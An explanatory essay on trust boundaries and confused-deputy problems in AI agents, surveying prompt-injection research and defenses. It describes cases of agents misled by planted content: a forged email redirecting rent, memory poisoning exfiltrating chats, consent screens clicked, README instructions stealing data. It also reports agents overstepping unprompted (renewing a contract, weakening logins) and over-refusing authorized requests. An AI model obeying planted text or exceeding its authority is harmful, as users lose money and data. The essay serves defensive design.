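# Trust boundaries in AI agents: how untrusted content can trigger a permitted action

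## What a trust boundary is, and how an agent works

A trust boundary is a place in a computer system where data or requests pass between parties that have different authority or deserve different degrees of trust. Security engineers look for these boundaries because data and requests should be checked there. The idea is older than modern AI, but AI agents have made it newly important. An agent is a language model that ordinary software runs in a loop. The model reads text, proposes an action such as a search or a payment, reads the result, and continues until the task is finished. Much of the text it reads comes from people who have no authority over the agent.

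Suppose an assistant can read its user's email and is allowed to make payments. Someone posing as the user's landlord sends an email saying that the landlord's account number has changed. When the user asks the assistant to pay the rent, it searches the mailbox, finds the email and pays the new account, so the money goes to the impostor. Nobody stole a password or broke into a machine, and every component worked as designed. The mail server delivered the email to its addressee, the search tool found an email about the rent, the model used the latest account number, and the payment tool made a kind of payment that the user had allowed.

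### Boundaries in ordinary software

Montana State University's *Threat Modeling* lecture slides define a trust boundary as the place "where the level of trust changes for data or code". Data and code cross these boundaries in different ways.

Data crosses a trust boundary when, for example, a visitor types a name into a web form and the website's program uses that text to look something up in a database. Anyone on the internet can type into the field, but the database takes its commands from the website. If the program pastes the text directly into a database command, a visitor can type something that the database engine will treat as part of the command. This is called SQL injection, after the database language SQL. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that one innocent-looking field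 can let an attacker extract or modify the entire database. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterized query. They write the command in advance with a gap for the value, and the program sends the value separately, so the engine never treats it as a command.

Execution crosses a boundary when a program gains higher privileges. An ordinary program cannot read the disk directly. It has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which can reach every file and all of memory. While handling the request, the kernel uses its nearly unlimited privileges on behalf of a program that has very few, so it has to check that the program's user is entitled to what was requested. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, found that operating systems of the time mostly ran with memory protection suspended or set to allow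 everything, and that in most of them a system service could not determine who had called it.

Engineers use the word "boundary" loosely. According to Shostack + Friends Blog's *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries (Threat Model Thursday)*, it can mean the conceptual location, the policy that should hold there, or the technical system that enforces the policy. The distinction matters because drawing a boundary on a diagram doesn't enforce it. The rent assistant has the location, since strangers' letters reach a program that can spend the user's money, but it has no policy for that location and nothing that would enforce one.

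The word "trust" also confuses some learners, so the blog's author has dropped it from the phrase in a new edition of a textbook. An earlier post, *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, finds the phrase in the 2003 edition of the security manual *Writing Secure Code* but not in the 2002 edition, though the search covered only one bookshelf and the phrase may well be older. The post also connects it with an established term, the "trusted computing base", which is the set of functions on which everything else depends. In this sense, a component is trusted if its failure would break the system's security, whether or not it deserves confidence.

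### Principals and the reference monitor

To check a request, a system needs to know whose request it is. In computer security, that party is called the principal. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and hence as "the unit of accountability". For agents, it helps to use the word slightly more broadly, for any person, organization or program in whose name someone speaks or acts. The user, the landlord and the letter's author are then all principals, though the letter's author has no authority over the user's money and wrote under the landlord's name.

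The reference monitor, a concept central to Anderson's report, does the checking. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would write their own programs for it. Anderson's panel therefore had to assume that a malicious user already had access to the computer. The panel proposed that the reference monitor check every reference a running program makes to data, other programs or devices against what the program's user is allowed to do. It also checks the kind of access, so that a user who may only read a file cannot change it.

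Anderson set three conditions for such a mechanism:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It runs on every reference, including those of the operating system itself.
- It is small enough for people to analyze and test it, so that they can be sure it is correct.

The last condition came from experience with operating systems of the time, which had more than 100,000 instructions. Anderson thought it virtually impossible to validate anything of that size.

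### One turn of an agent

The software around the model is called the harness. It assembles the context, which is the single sequence of text that the model reads before it produces its next output, and it carries out the model's tool calls. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of OpenAI's coding agent Codex in detail. One turn runs from the user's message to the agent's reply, and may contain many passes through the loop. For the rent assistant it would go roughly like this:

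1. The harness assembles the context: the developer's instructions, descriptions of the mail-search and payment tools, and the user's request to pay the rent.
2. The model produces either a final answer or a request for a tool call. Here it proposes a search of the mailbox for the landlord's details.
3. The harness runs the search.
4. The harness appends the result, including the forged letter, to the context and sends the whole sequence to the model again.
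5. The model proposes a payment, with an amount and an account number. The harness makes the payment and appends the receipt.
6. The model produces a message telling the user that the rent is paid, and the turn ends.

In Codex, each message in the context has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in descending order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. A tool's result comes back as a separate type of item, with an identifier that links it to the call that produced it. In the format Bolin shows, nothing in that item records who wrote the text inside. Each new context begins with an exact copy of the old one, which lets the system reuse earlier computation. The letter therefore stays in the context for every later step, and an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in a turn. The letter is removed only when the context grows too long and the harness replaces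 it with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

The model emits a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments, and the harness extracts the arguments and runs the operation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The request is the proposed action, and the operation the harness runs is the executed action. A reference monitor can sit between the two.

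Whether an application can check a tool call before it runs depends on who runs the tool. When a developer's own application executes the call, it sees the proposal first and can refuse it. Anthropic also offers tools that run on its own servers, such as web search, and the application usually learns of those calls after they have finished. In Codex, the sandbox that the harness describes to the model covers only the built-in shell tool. Tools that a user connects from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. Agent designers therefore have to arrange, tool by tool, for the monitor to run every time, as Anderson requires.

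*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, bases its approach on this gap between what a model proposes and what the system executes. Under its definition, a prohibited action is not a security violation if the system blocks it before execution. If a model proposes a payment to a thief and the harness blocks it, the user loses nothing. The paper therefore treats the model as an untrusted component, just as an operating system treats an ordinary program. The trusted components are the host operating system, the isolation mechanisms, the policy and the reference monitor.

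*SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, draws the boundary differently. It puts the model's weights and the developer's standing instructions inside the trusted computing base, while also calling the model an untrusted code generator whose outputs need validation. These positions are compatible because the survey's trusted computing base includes any component whose compromise would undermine security, and someone who tampered with the weights could influence every proposal the model makes. For deciding where to put checks, however, leaving the model out seems the better choice. An ordinary letter misled the rent assistant without any tampering with its weights, and a safeguard that depends on the model's good judgment fails against such a letter.

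A monitor outside the model is only as good as its policy. If the policy lets this assistant make payments for this user, the monitor will allow the rent payment. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what the user meant, and that verifying this remains an open research problem. The paper also reviews eleven published attacks on agents. It classes all eleven as failures to control where information flowed, but only three as failures to check every request. This suggests that adding a checkpoint is the easier part of the work, though the proportions are weak evidence because the paper's researchers chose the cases and most concern leaked secrets rather than misdirected payments.

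### Indirect prompt injection

Attacks that reach an agent through content it reads are usually called indirect prompt injection, a name that builds on the earlier term "prompt injection". In September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, could abandon a translation task when the text to be translated contained instructions. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name by analogy with SQL injection, because developers were joining their own instructions to a stranger's text in one string. Willison (2025) later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, with coining the term in May 2022. Willison first hoped for a fix like the parameterized query, which would keep instructions and data in separate slots, but by April 2023 had concluded that this was extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on the current architecture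 of language models, which take in both as one stream of text.

In these early cases the person typing was the attacker. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks in which the user is innocent and the attacker has written something that the application will retrieve, such as text in a web page, code repository or email. The paper introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" for these attacks and demonstrated them on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and the researchers' own test applications. It also anticipated attacks, with no human involved at any step, on assistants that read mail, hold personal data and send messages. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), makes the same distinction in its definition, in which a third party mounts the attack and often harms the primary user.

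The rent letter fits that description but doesn't fit narrower ones neatly. David C describes indirect prompt injection as an outsider's text that the system ends up treating as an instruction, such as a command to the screening software that a job applicant hides in a CV. The rent letter makes a false statement about an account number but contains no command. A human secretary might have believed it too, and a model that never mistook data for instructions could still pay the wrong person. The broader usage, which seems more useful here, covers any text that someone plants in an agent's reading so that the agent does what that person wants.

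### Where the boundaries lie in an agent

Outside text first reaches the agent when it enters the context. Dehghantanha holds that web pages, uploaded documents and emails must count as hostile at this point, unlike vetted collections with controlled access. This advice is sound but hard to follow in a mailbox, where the user wants the assistant to act on what strangers write. David C relays a stricter rule from an online discussion, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. Under this rule, an assistant that had just read a letter from an unknown sender could not make any payments, which would have protected the rent money but also prevented the service the user wanted.

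The next boundary is where the agent calls a tool, which turns text into an action. The payment tool acts with the user's authority, but on an account number that the letter's author supplied. Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because someone who lacks its authority has led it to use that authority on their behalf.

Writing to memory is also an action, though it may look harmless because nothing leaves the system. Many assistants save notes and load them into later conversations, so a sentence from an outsider can reappear weeks later as if the user had said it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a published case in the ChatGPT app for Mac computers. Text in an untrusted document or website led the app to store instructions in its memory, and from then on the app sent the user's conversations to an attacker's server. The paper argues that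 third-party text should never have been able to influence the memory, which presumably served as a trusted record of the user's preferences. In the rent example, the assistant might save a note with a false account number for the landlord. It would then pay the wrong person every month, even after the user had deleted the letter.

A trust boundary also lies where one agent hands work to another. Dehghantanha lists open message channels and weak authentication between agents as the typical preconditions for attacks at this boundary, with failures that can cascade from agent to agent. Even perfect authentication doesn't show where the information in a message originally came from. Suppose one agent reads the mail and another makes payments. If the mail agent reports an account number for the landlord, the payment agent can verify that the mail agent sent the report, but it can't tell from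 this that the number came from a stranger's letter.

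## The confused deputy: misused authority without a malicious component

The term "confused deputy" comes from a story about a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. Norm Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), places the events about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, and says only inessential details have changed. The company lost its billing records even though every program did what its programmers had written it to do.

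### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare kept the compiler in a directory named SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The loss came about in these steps:

1. Tymshare's programmers made the compiler collect statistics on which language features customers used, and write them to a file in SYSX named STAT.
2. To make this possible, they gave the compiler a "home files license", a permission to write to any file in its own directory.
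3. The same directory held BILL, the file with the billing information.
4. A customer learned the name of BILL and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output.
5. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and asked to open the file for writing. The operating system found that the compiler held the license and opened the file, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

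No check failed here. The operating system checked whether this program had permission to write in this directory, and it did.

Hardy considers several repairs to the compiler and rejects them all. The compiler can't refuse files outside the customer's directory, because customers have good reasons to send output elsewhere. It can't refuse everything in SYSX, because someone with legitimate access to that directory might want output there. If it refused BILL by name, the programmers would have to revise it whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare granted the license, which made it wrong without anyone changing it.

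Hardy traces the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It gets one from the customer who runs it and the other from Tymshare, through the license. The programmers meant the compiler to use the license for the statistics and the customer's authority for the debugging output, but a request to open a file couldn't specify which applied. Hardy doesn't say whether the customer meant any harm, and his diagnosis applies either way.

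Computer scientist Alan Karp defines the term in a mailing-list thread, Miller's *Gemini discusses Confused Deputy* (2026): "A confused deputy uses its permissions on a resource designated by someone else." Karp adds that people often mistake the problem for a bug in the deputy, such as a failure to clean up its inputs. The deputy could look up what the requester is allowed to do, but in some settings, such as health care, it could break the law by knowing this.

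### Ambient authority and the capability cure

The compiler's license is an example of ambient authority, which applies to whatever a program names, whoever supplied the name. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to doors that have no keys and open for anyone entitled to enter. Unix file permissions work this way. A program asks for a file by name without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

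Tymshare first tried to patch the problem with a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. The compiler could then request BILL under the customer's authority, and the request would properly fail. But some applications needed more than two authorities, and programs also held authority over things other than files, so the changes spread through the system.

Hardy became convinced that the solution was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the customer gives it another for the debugging output. A customer with no right to BILL has no capability for it to give the compiler, and typing the file's name has no effect. Hardy reports that systems built on capabilities were usually smaller because capabilities replaced many special-purpose mechanisms,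 though he had feared they would fill up the computer's storage.

The usual alternative is an access control list, which records who may use each resource. Tyler Close, in *ACLs don't* (2009), argues that access lists cannot make correct decisions when an interaction involves more than two principals, because the information they would need gets lost as one party passes a message to another. Hardy leaves a version of this claim as an exercise, with the hint that the statistics file needs protection too. If Tymshare had narrowed the license to STAT alone, BILL would have been safe, but a customer could still have named STAT as the destination for debugging output. The operating system would then have received two requests to write to STAT, from the same compiler, run by the same customer. It should grant the one that records statistics and refuse the one that stores debugging output. An access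 list contains nothing that distinguishes them, so the system would have to grant both or refuse both.

Miller and colleagues explain why changing the list can't fix the problem. The list is attached to the resource and identifies the users, so a program needs a separate way to name the resource it wants. The operating system therefore receives the name and the right separately, and can combine a name supplied by one party with a right held by another. Close finds the same error behind cross-site request forgery, an attack in which a hostile web page causes a visitor's browser to send a request to another site. The other site can identify the browser but can't detect that the hostile page prompted the request.

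*Stack Inspection*, a paper on permission checks inside running programs, describes an alternative defense, a basic algorithm that grants access only if every direct and indirect caller holds the permission. This would have protected the billing file, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording statistics, assuming that customers had no right to write to STAT. The method has a further weakness for AI agents because an email's text arrives as data. A list of callers would include the user and the harness but not the stranger who wrote the email.

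A program that uses capabilities can still become a confused deputy. Miller and colleagues point out that a program holding several capabilities can go wrong if it tries each one until a request succeeds, so it has to keep track of what each is for.

### The argument for agents

The compiler's problem carries over to agents through an argument with three premises:

1. The agent holds authority that some authors of the text it reads lack.
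2. That text can influence which call the agent proposes.
3. The check at the tool looks at the agent's authority and not at who prompted the call.

An author who lacks the authority to take an action can therefore get it carried out, but this does not show how often that happens.

An agent meets the authority condition of the confused deputy problem as soon as it can both act for its user and read outside material. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) give the example of an inbox, which the agent needs permission to read and which also contains text from strangers. They describe prompt injection as a way around authorization, in which untrusted content takes effect with the user's authority.

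*The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) provides direct evidence that text influences tool calls. It tested browser agents on pages that asked them to approve access to an account, or to register a web address where a service would send automatic notices. The user's task had mentioned neither. Consent screens exist so that the account holder can decide, but here the agent clicked instead. Even when the model was told that only the user's task could authorize such a grant, 7 of 10 attacks on the consent screen still succeeded.

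*SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traced the code of OpenClaw and three related open-source systems that connect models to chat channels and tools. It found checks on whether a message could reach the agent and whether a tool was reserved for the owner, but none that checked a tool call against the user's permissions or the source of the content behind it. OpenClaw's developers chose this deliberately, because their security policy assumes a personal assistant with one trusted operator. That assumption covers who types the requests, but the assistant also reads documents written by other people.

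Each remedy makes one of the premises false. A designer can remove authority, for instance by not giving a payment tool to an agent that reads strangers' mail. A designer can also try to weaken the influence of outside text by training the model or filtering what it reads. Or the designer can have the tool check more than the agent's own authority. Capabilities are a remedy of this last kind, because each request must include the right to use the resource.

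Hossen's experiment shows that changing the check can be enough to stop an attack. Before the agent started, the system fixed the permitted application and account, or web address, from the user's task. The service then accepted only requests that matched. The page still led the agent to send the request in all 70 attack runs, but the service rejected every one. In the control runs, where the task had named the action, it always went through. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) likewise counts an injection as successful only when an unauthorized call runs.

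However, Hossen's gate depends on the user naming the thing in advance. A user who says "pay the rent" doesn't give an account number, so the system would have to get it from somewhere else, such as a list of payees the user had already approved.

Restricting authority also has limits. *DelegateGuard* (2026) adapts capabilities to agents that delegate work to other agents. The user's authorization becomes a grant that covers certain purposes, operations and destinations, and each agent can narrow the grant it passes on but never widen it. The paper proves that this design stops an agent from gaining authority its parent lacked. It also proves that no monitor of this kind can prevent a leak to a permitted destination that outsiders can see if the monitor ignores the content and quantity of what the agent sends. Such a monitor cannot distinguish a routine message to a permitted address from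 one that contains a secret.

### Where the analogy strains

Hardy's compiler was going to write debugging output anyway, and the customer's one wrong argument changed only where it went. The rent assistant from the previous section is similar, since the user asked for a payment and the impostor supplied the account number. But outside text can also lead an agent to take an action that nobody requested. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that is summarizing customer emails when one of them leads it to send the customer data to an outsider. Checking the arguments of the expected call does not prevent an unexpected one. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to all the agent's tools.

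Capabilities also only partly solve the problem for AI agents. Once the programmers had rewritten the compiler to use one capability for statistics and another for debugging output, it would do so every time. A model with two capabilities chooses between them after reading the outsider's text, so the text can influence the choice. Capabilities are more reliable if ordinary software limits that choice. For example, a rent assistant could hold a capability to pay only one particular account, so it could not pay the account in the forged letter. If the landlord really did change accounts, the assistant could not pay the new one until the user issued a new capability, but that seems an acceptable inconvenience for rent.

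Researchers also disagree about how much the term covers. In the framework by Siu, He and colleagues, a confused deputy attack occurs when the authenticated user asks for something that the agent is allowed to access but the user is not, such as everyone's salaries. Hardy's customer fits this definition, but the impostor in the rent example does not, because the impostor never made a request as the agent's user. The framework covers outside text under indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction comes from an unauthenticated source and the action does not serve the user's task.

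That definition handles cases like the rent letter poorly. The paper describes a cooking assistant that orders ingredients and charges a particular payment card because of an instruction on the recipe website. The text calls this a security violation even though the purchase serves the user's task, since only the user should choose the card. Yet the paper's formal condition allows an instruction from an unauthenticated source whenever the resulting action serves the task, so the purchase counts as secure. The formal condition is too permissive. Paying the rent also serves the user's task, but the payment is wrong because a stranger chose the account. Karp's broader definition handles both examples because it depends on who designated the resource.

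### Are language models "inherently confusable"?

David C accepts the comparison with the confused deputy but warns that language models are "inherently confusable". Engineers can fix a classical confused deputy, but a language model has no internal mechanism that separates instructions from data as a database engine does. Developers should therefore reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks without expecting to eliminate them, and use safeguards outside the model to limit what the system can do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use for a language model.

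One objection is that some of the confusion comes from missing information. SudoBench tests this with 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. In a typical pair, a user asks the agent to read a memo and complete its action items, one of which is to email a client's contact list to a colleague. The request and memo are worded identically in both versions, but the agent should comply if a verified member of staff wrote the memo and refuse if an unverified outsider did. Other pairs change whether the user has permission for the action.

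The researchers tested ten leading models from the spring of 2026, first with no information about authors or permissions, then with a label on each tool result and a list of what the session could do. They also calculated what would happen if a perfect check outside the model blocked every unauthorized call.

| Condition | Unauthorized requests refused | Authorized requests completed | Pairs with both correct |
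|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 40% | 61% | 6% |
| Labels and permissions | 86% | 63% | 49% |
| Labels, permissions and a perfect check | 100% | 63% | 63% |

With no information, the two versions of a pair look the same to the model, so the 6% reflects chance variation. The rise from 40% to 86% suggests that much of the model's apparent confusion comes from not being told who is speaking.

The remaining errors support David C, however. Models still carried out about one unauthorized request in seven, and the scenarios were fixed, with no attacker revising the text after each failure. When the researchers placed false labels or permissions inside a document, models followed them in 25 of 300 runs, although six of the ten models never did. Some models were safe mostly because they declined to act. GPT-5.4 and three others refused 98–100% of unauthorized requests but completed only 33–61%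 of authorized ones. In 22% of 500 audited failures on authorized requests, the model objected simply because the material was sensitive, without mentioning anyone's authority. A check outside the model can't fix these failures because it can block calls but not make them.

The contrast with classical deputies is also less sharp than David C suggests. Tymshare's compiler could be confused as long as it received bare names and held ambient authority. Rewriting the compiler alone would not have fixed this, because the surrounding system had to handle authority differently. A designer can likewise accept that the model will sometimes be confused and still build a system in which the confusion doesn't lead to a payment. On this reading, David C's claim is plausible about models but leaves open how safe a whole system can be.

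How much the surrounding system can do depends on what information it needs. SudoBench notes that software can detect when a user lacks permission by checking a list. But when the answer depends on who wrote the memo, an access list is not enough, because the check has to know which content caused the call, and this is the information that Close describes as lost.

### Where the intent lies

In the rent example, the harmful intent comes from an outside author, and no component is malicious. By contrast, a malicious browser extension could exploit a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The security company Manifold Security published research on the flaw in July 2026, which Constantin (2026) summarizes in *AI agent security*. Claude for Chrome started any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicked, but did not verify that the click came from the user. Another extension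 in the same browser could forge the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical if the user had let Claude act without asking.

According to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* (2026), Manifold reported the problem on May 21, Anthropic acknowledged it the next day, and the version released on July 7 still had it. An earlier fix had limited the requests to an approved list but, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026), had not changed who could make them.

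Claude for Chrome resembles a deputy here because it used its own access on another program's behalf. But the attack required hostile software on the user's machine, and it worked without any misleading text for the model to read. The false request arrived through the channel reserved for the user, so neither training the model to distrust web pages nor labelling the author of every email would have helped. The remedy is to verify that the click is real and to remove the hostile extension. Siu, He and colleagues likewise separate tampered tools, such as an ordering tool that secretly redirects a purchase, from attacks that work through what the agent reads.

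An agent can misuse its authority even when there is no attacker. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies published in August, gives the hypothetical example of an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The company may permit both the vendor and the amount, but renewal means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would recognize a new commitment and ask a manager, and conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover the case. The agent may instead reason that renewal helps it process the invoices.

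OpenAI's example is hypothetical, but Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report real behavior of this general kind in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*. They studied computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. They looked for unsafe actions that departed from the user's intentions when neither the instruction nor anything on the computer was malicious. They excluded simple slips, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save". In one case, the user wanted an account with restricted access to a machine, and the agent switched on password logins for the whole system, which weakened its security.

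The researchers started with 66 harmless tasks from OSWorld, a standard test of computer-use agents. A language model proposed harms that could plausibly occur during each task, along with small wording changes that would make those harms more likely, which produced 361 starting points. For each one, the system ran an agent on the reworded instruction, examined what it did, and revised the wording up to ten times. Other models checked that the instruction remained realistic and contained no request for the harm.

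When GPT-5 revised the instructions, the search produced harmful behavior from Claude 4.5 Haiku for 72.5% of the starting points in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks that used several applications. The figures were 81.6% and 67.8% for OpenAI's Operator, and 85.0% and 86.7% for Claude 4.5 Opus, which was tested on a smaller sample. Most of the harms were of low or medium severity, but about a tenth of the starting points led Haiku to harm that the automatic evaluator rated high or critical. Human reviewers upheld 79.5% of a sample of the harms the evaluator had flagged.

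These percentages don't measure how often agents cause harm in everyday use, because Jones and colleagues searched for wordings that would fail, and most of those that succeeded had been revised at least once. For Haiku and Operator, they counted only tasks whose original wording had caused no harm in five runs. The study does show that ordinary-looking instructions can produce such behavior in more than one model. When the researchers gave 117 confirmed instructions to seven other agents, between 35% and 54% of the instructions caused harm at least once in three attempts, depending on the agent. Many of the instructions left a limit unstated, as when a vague request to clean up led an agent to delete too much.

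### A boundary that holds whatever the cause

OpenAI's guide concludes that limits on an agent should hold "when context is malicious or an agent is mistaken". This makes sense because when a call reaches the tool, the system usually can't tell whether a stranger's letter or the agent's own reasoning produced it, and an unauthorized contract binds the company either way. In the invoice example, a filter for planted instructions would find none, but a rule that the agent may not sign contracts would stop the renewal whether the idea came from an email or from the agent.

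The guide applies the same reasoning to an agent that fixes a bug in a company's code. The code repository contains instructions to install unapproved software and turn off a security test. The agent may be deceived, but the company loses only some time, because the repository's own rules block both changes and the agent can propose a fix but not deploy it.

This works because the company never wants the agent to do those things by itself, which isn't true of many other actions. Claude for Chrome is meant to read the user's email, so a limit that ignored what caused the action would have allowed the forged click. In SudoBench's memo scenarios, the agent should email a colleague if a member of staff asked for it, but not if an outsider asked for the same email, so a boundary that ignores who wrote the request has to allow both or refuse both.

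The choice of boundary therefore depends on the action. If the agent should never complete the action alone, a fixed limit is simpler and covers causes of misuse that nobody has thought of. If the action is right when one person requests it and wrong when another does, the system must either track where the request came from or ask the user. Paying the landlord's new account is the second kind of action. The assistant could ask the user about every new account number, but the user would then have to confirm the change even when the landlord really had written the letter.

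## Whether a model can keep instructions apart from data

If a model never mistook an outsider's text for an instruction, many prompt injections would fail before any tool call reached a check. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by enforcing a separation between commands and data, which language models lack.

### Commands and values in a database

A parameterized query fits on one line:

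`SELECT balance FROM accounts WHERE owner = ?`

The question mark is a placeholder for the name the visitor typed, which the website's program sends separately. The engine parses the line first, and this determines that it will find the rows where the owner equals some value and return the balance. It can then only compare the visitor's text with the names in the table. If a visitor types a fragment of SQL, the engine looks for an account owner with that name and presumably finds none.

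The fix for SQL injection spread slowly. David C writes that the attack was first described in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and that better defaults have since made it rare on websites.

A parameterized query keeps a value from being run as a command, but it doesn't check that the value is the right one. A visitor who types another customer's name will see that customer's balance unless another part of the system checks who is asking.

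### One sequence of tokens

A language model has no step that corresponds to the engine's parsing. Software splits the whole context into tokens, which are short pieces of text. The model uses all the tokens so far to calculate how likely each possible token is to come next. The software picks one, adds it to the end, and runs the calculation again. David C writes that "there is only ever 'next token'". The model generates a proposed payment this way, one token at a time, and every word of the email supposedly from the landlord is an input to the calculation.

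The context contains markers that show where the developer's instructions end and a tool's result begins. The harness controls these markers, so an outsider who can only write an email can't necessarily forge them. But the markers are tokens too, and their effect depends on what the model learned about them in training.

The markers do affect models' internal activity. Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of four open-weight models. The classifiers identified with 97.5–100% accuracy whether a passage was formatted as a system prompt, a user message, a retrieved document or a memory record. When Leong removed the markers, accuracy fell to chance, so the classifiers were detecting formatting, not which sources to trust. In 1,895 trials, altering the models' activity along the directions that encoded the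 source never changed whether the model mentioned the tool in question.

David C's statement that the technology "inherently does not distinguish" between instructions and data is therefore too strong if it means that models carry no information about sources. But he is right that models do not enforce the distinction. A database engine cannot run a value as a command, whereas a model has only a learned tendency to treat passages differently when they are marked differently.

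### Strengthening the tendency

The easiest measure is to mark untrusted passages more clearly, for example by enclosing them in tags. David C reports that Microsoft found several marking techniques that make injection harder. David C also warns against filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword a request in endless ways.

Developers can also tell the model to watch for injections, though this may achieve little without training. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) added such an instruction to Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and the overall attack success rate fell from 16.97% to 14.75%. The rate fell from 32% to 9% on travel tasks but rose from 31% to 37% on banking tasks. After the researchers trained the model to use the instruction, the overall rate was 1.05%.

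Developers can also train the model to rank its sources, for instance by message roles like those in Codex. They can give it examples in which a tool's result contradicts the user's request, and reward it for following the user. This teaches the model which source to follow when they conflict, but an outsider's text doesn't always conflict with the user's request.

The third approach is to train the model on injections that have already worked. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. An automated attacker plants text in simulated tasks, the developer keeps the text that hijacked the agent, and the agent trains on those cases until it ignores the planted text and finishes the user's task. Some methods train the agent to act as it would have if the text had been clean. Others show it pairs of responses and reward the one that serves the user. *GPT-Red* (2026)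 describes an automated attacker that OpenAI's researchers built for this purpose.

Such training can help a great deal. *SecPO* (2026) tested its trained model against three attacks that adapt to their target, and the most successful one worked 13.3% of the time. The highest success rate against Meta-SecAlign, an earlier model trained to resist injections, was 94.0%.

But training on a larger collection of attacks doesn't guarantee a better defense. He and colleagues ran two automated attackers against the small model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. They trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three unfamiliar attacks on 40 tasks. The strongest attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's injections in 19 tasks and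 the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11.

Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on the larger collection of attacks gave worse results in three of four setups. The article's summary says that training on more attacks "left agents easier to hijack", but the comparison is between two trained models, so it doesn't show that agents would have been safer without training. The test was also small, and the researchers chose its 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them.

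He and colleagues attribute the difference partly to repetition. An automated attacker that finds one successful approach tends to reword it, so thousands of examples may teach the agent to resist only a few kinds of attack. Their system rewards the attacker for finding new kinds. On the same 40 tasks, attacks revised over about 250 attempts hijacked agents trained with it at most 10% of the time.

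Training can also make an agent too cautious. A model can refuse a user's harmful request, but an agent that encounters an injection has to ignore the planted text and still use the genuine information around it. He and colleagues note that if training scores each task only as a whole, the agent may learn to give up whenever text it reads looks suspicious. Their method scores individual tokens instead, and the trained Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, up from 61.86% before training.

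### When the data contains instructions the user wants followed

All these measures assume that a passage is either an instruction or data, but a software project's setup guide, usually a file called README, is both. A user who asks an agent to install the software wants it to read that file and follow its instructions. If the model treated everything in the file only as information, it couldn't do the job.

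In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when an outsider has altered a software installation guide. They took 500 real README files and added instructions that would lead an agent to send the user's private data to an attacker. An attacker could plant such instructions by publishing a project, or by getting a documentation change past a popular project's reviewers. The agent already had permission to read files, run commands and use the network, because installing software often requires all three.

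The highest success rate for the theft on a commercial computer-use agent was 85%, and results were consistent across five programming languages and three positions in the file. Models from four families also complied with the planted instructions in a simulated environment. The researchers tested 12 rule-based detectors and 6 based on language models, but neither kind caught the instructions reliably without raising too many false alarms. None of the 15 participants in a separate study noticed the planted instructions.

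Fifteen people is a small sample, but the result suggests that the difficulty isn't unique to language models. The planted step is an instruction just like the steps around it, and it appears in a document that the user told the agent to follow. It is wrong because the user let the guide's author decide how to install the software, but not what happens to personal files. To reject the step, an agent has to judge what the task requires, which it can't determine by sorting text into instructions and data.

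### When the data contains no instruction

The rent letter, by contrast, contains no instruction to reject. An assistant that separated instructions from data perfectly would still copy the false account number into the payment form, just as a parameterized database query accepts any value for its parameter.

Ranking the sources doesn't help either, because the user's request and the letter don't conflict. The user asked the assistant to pay the rent, and the letter appears to supply a missing detail. The assistant would have to question whether the statement is true or whether the sender is allowed to change the account, which might require a record of the landlord's earlier details.

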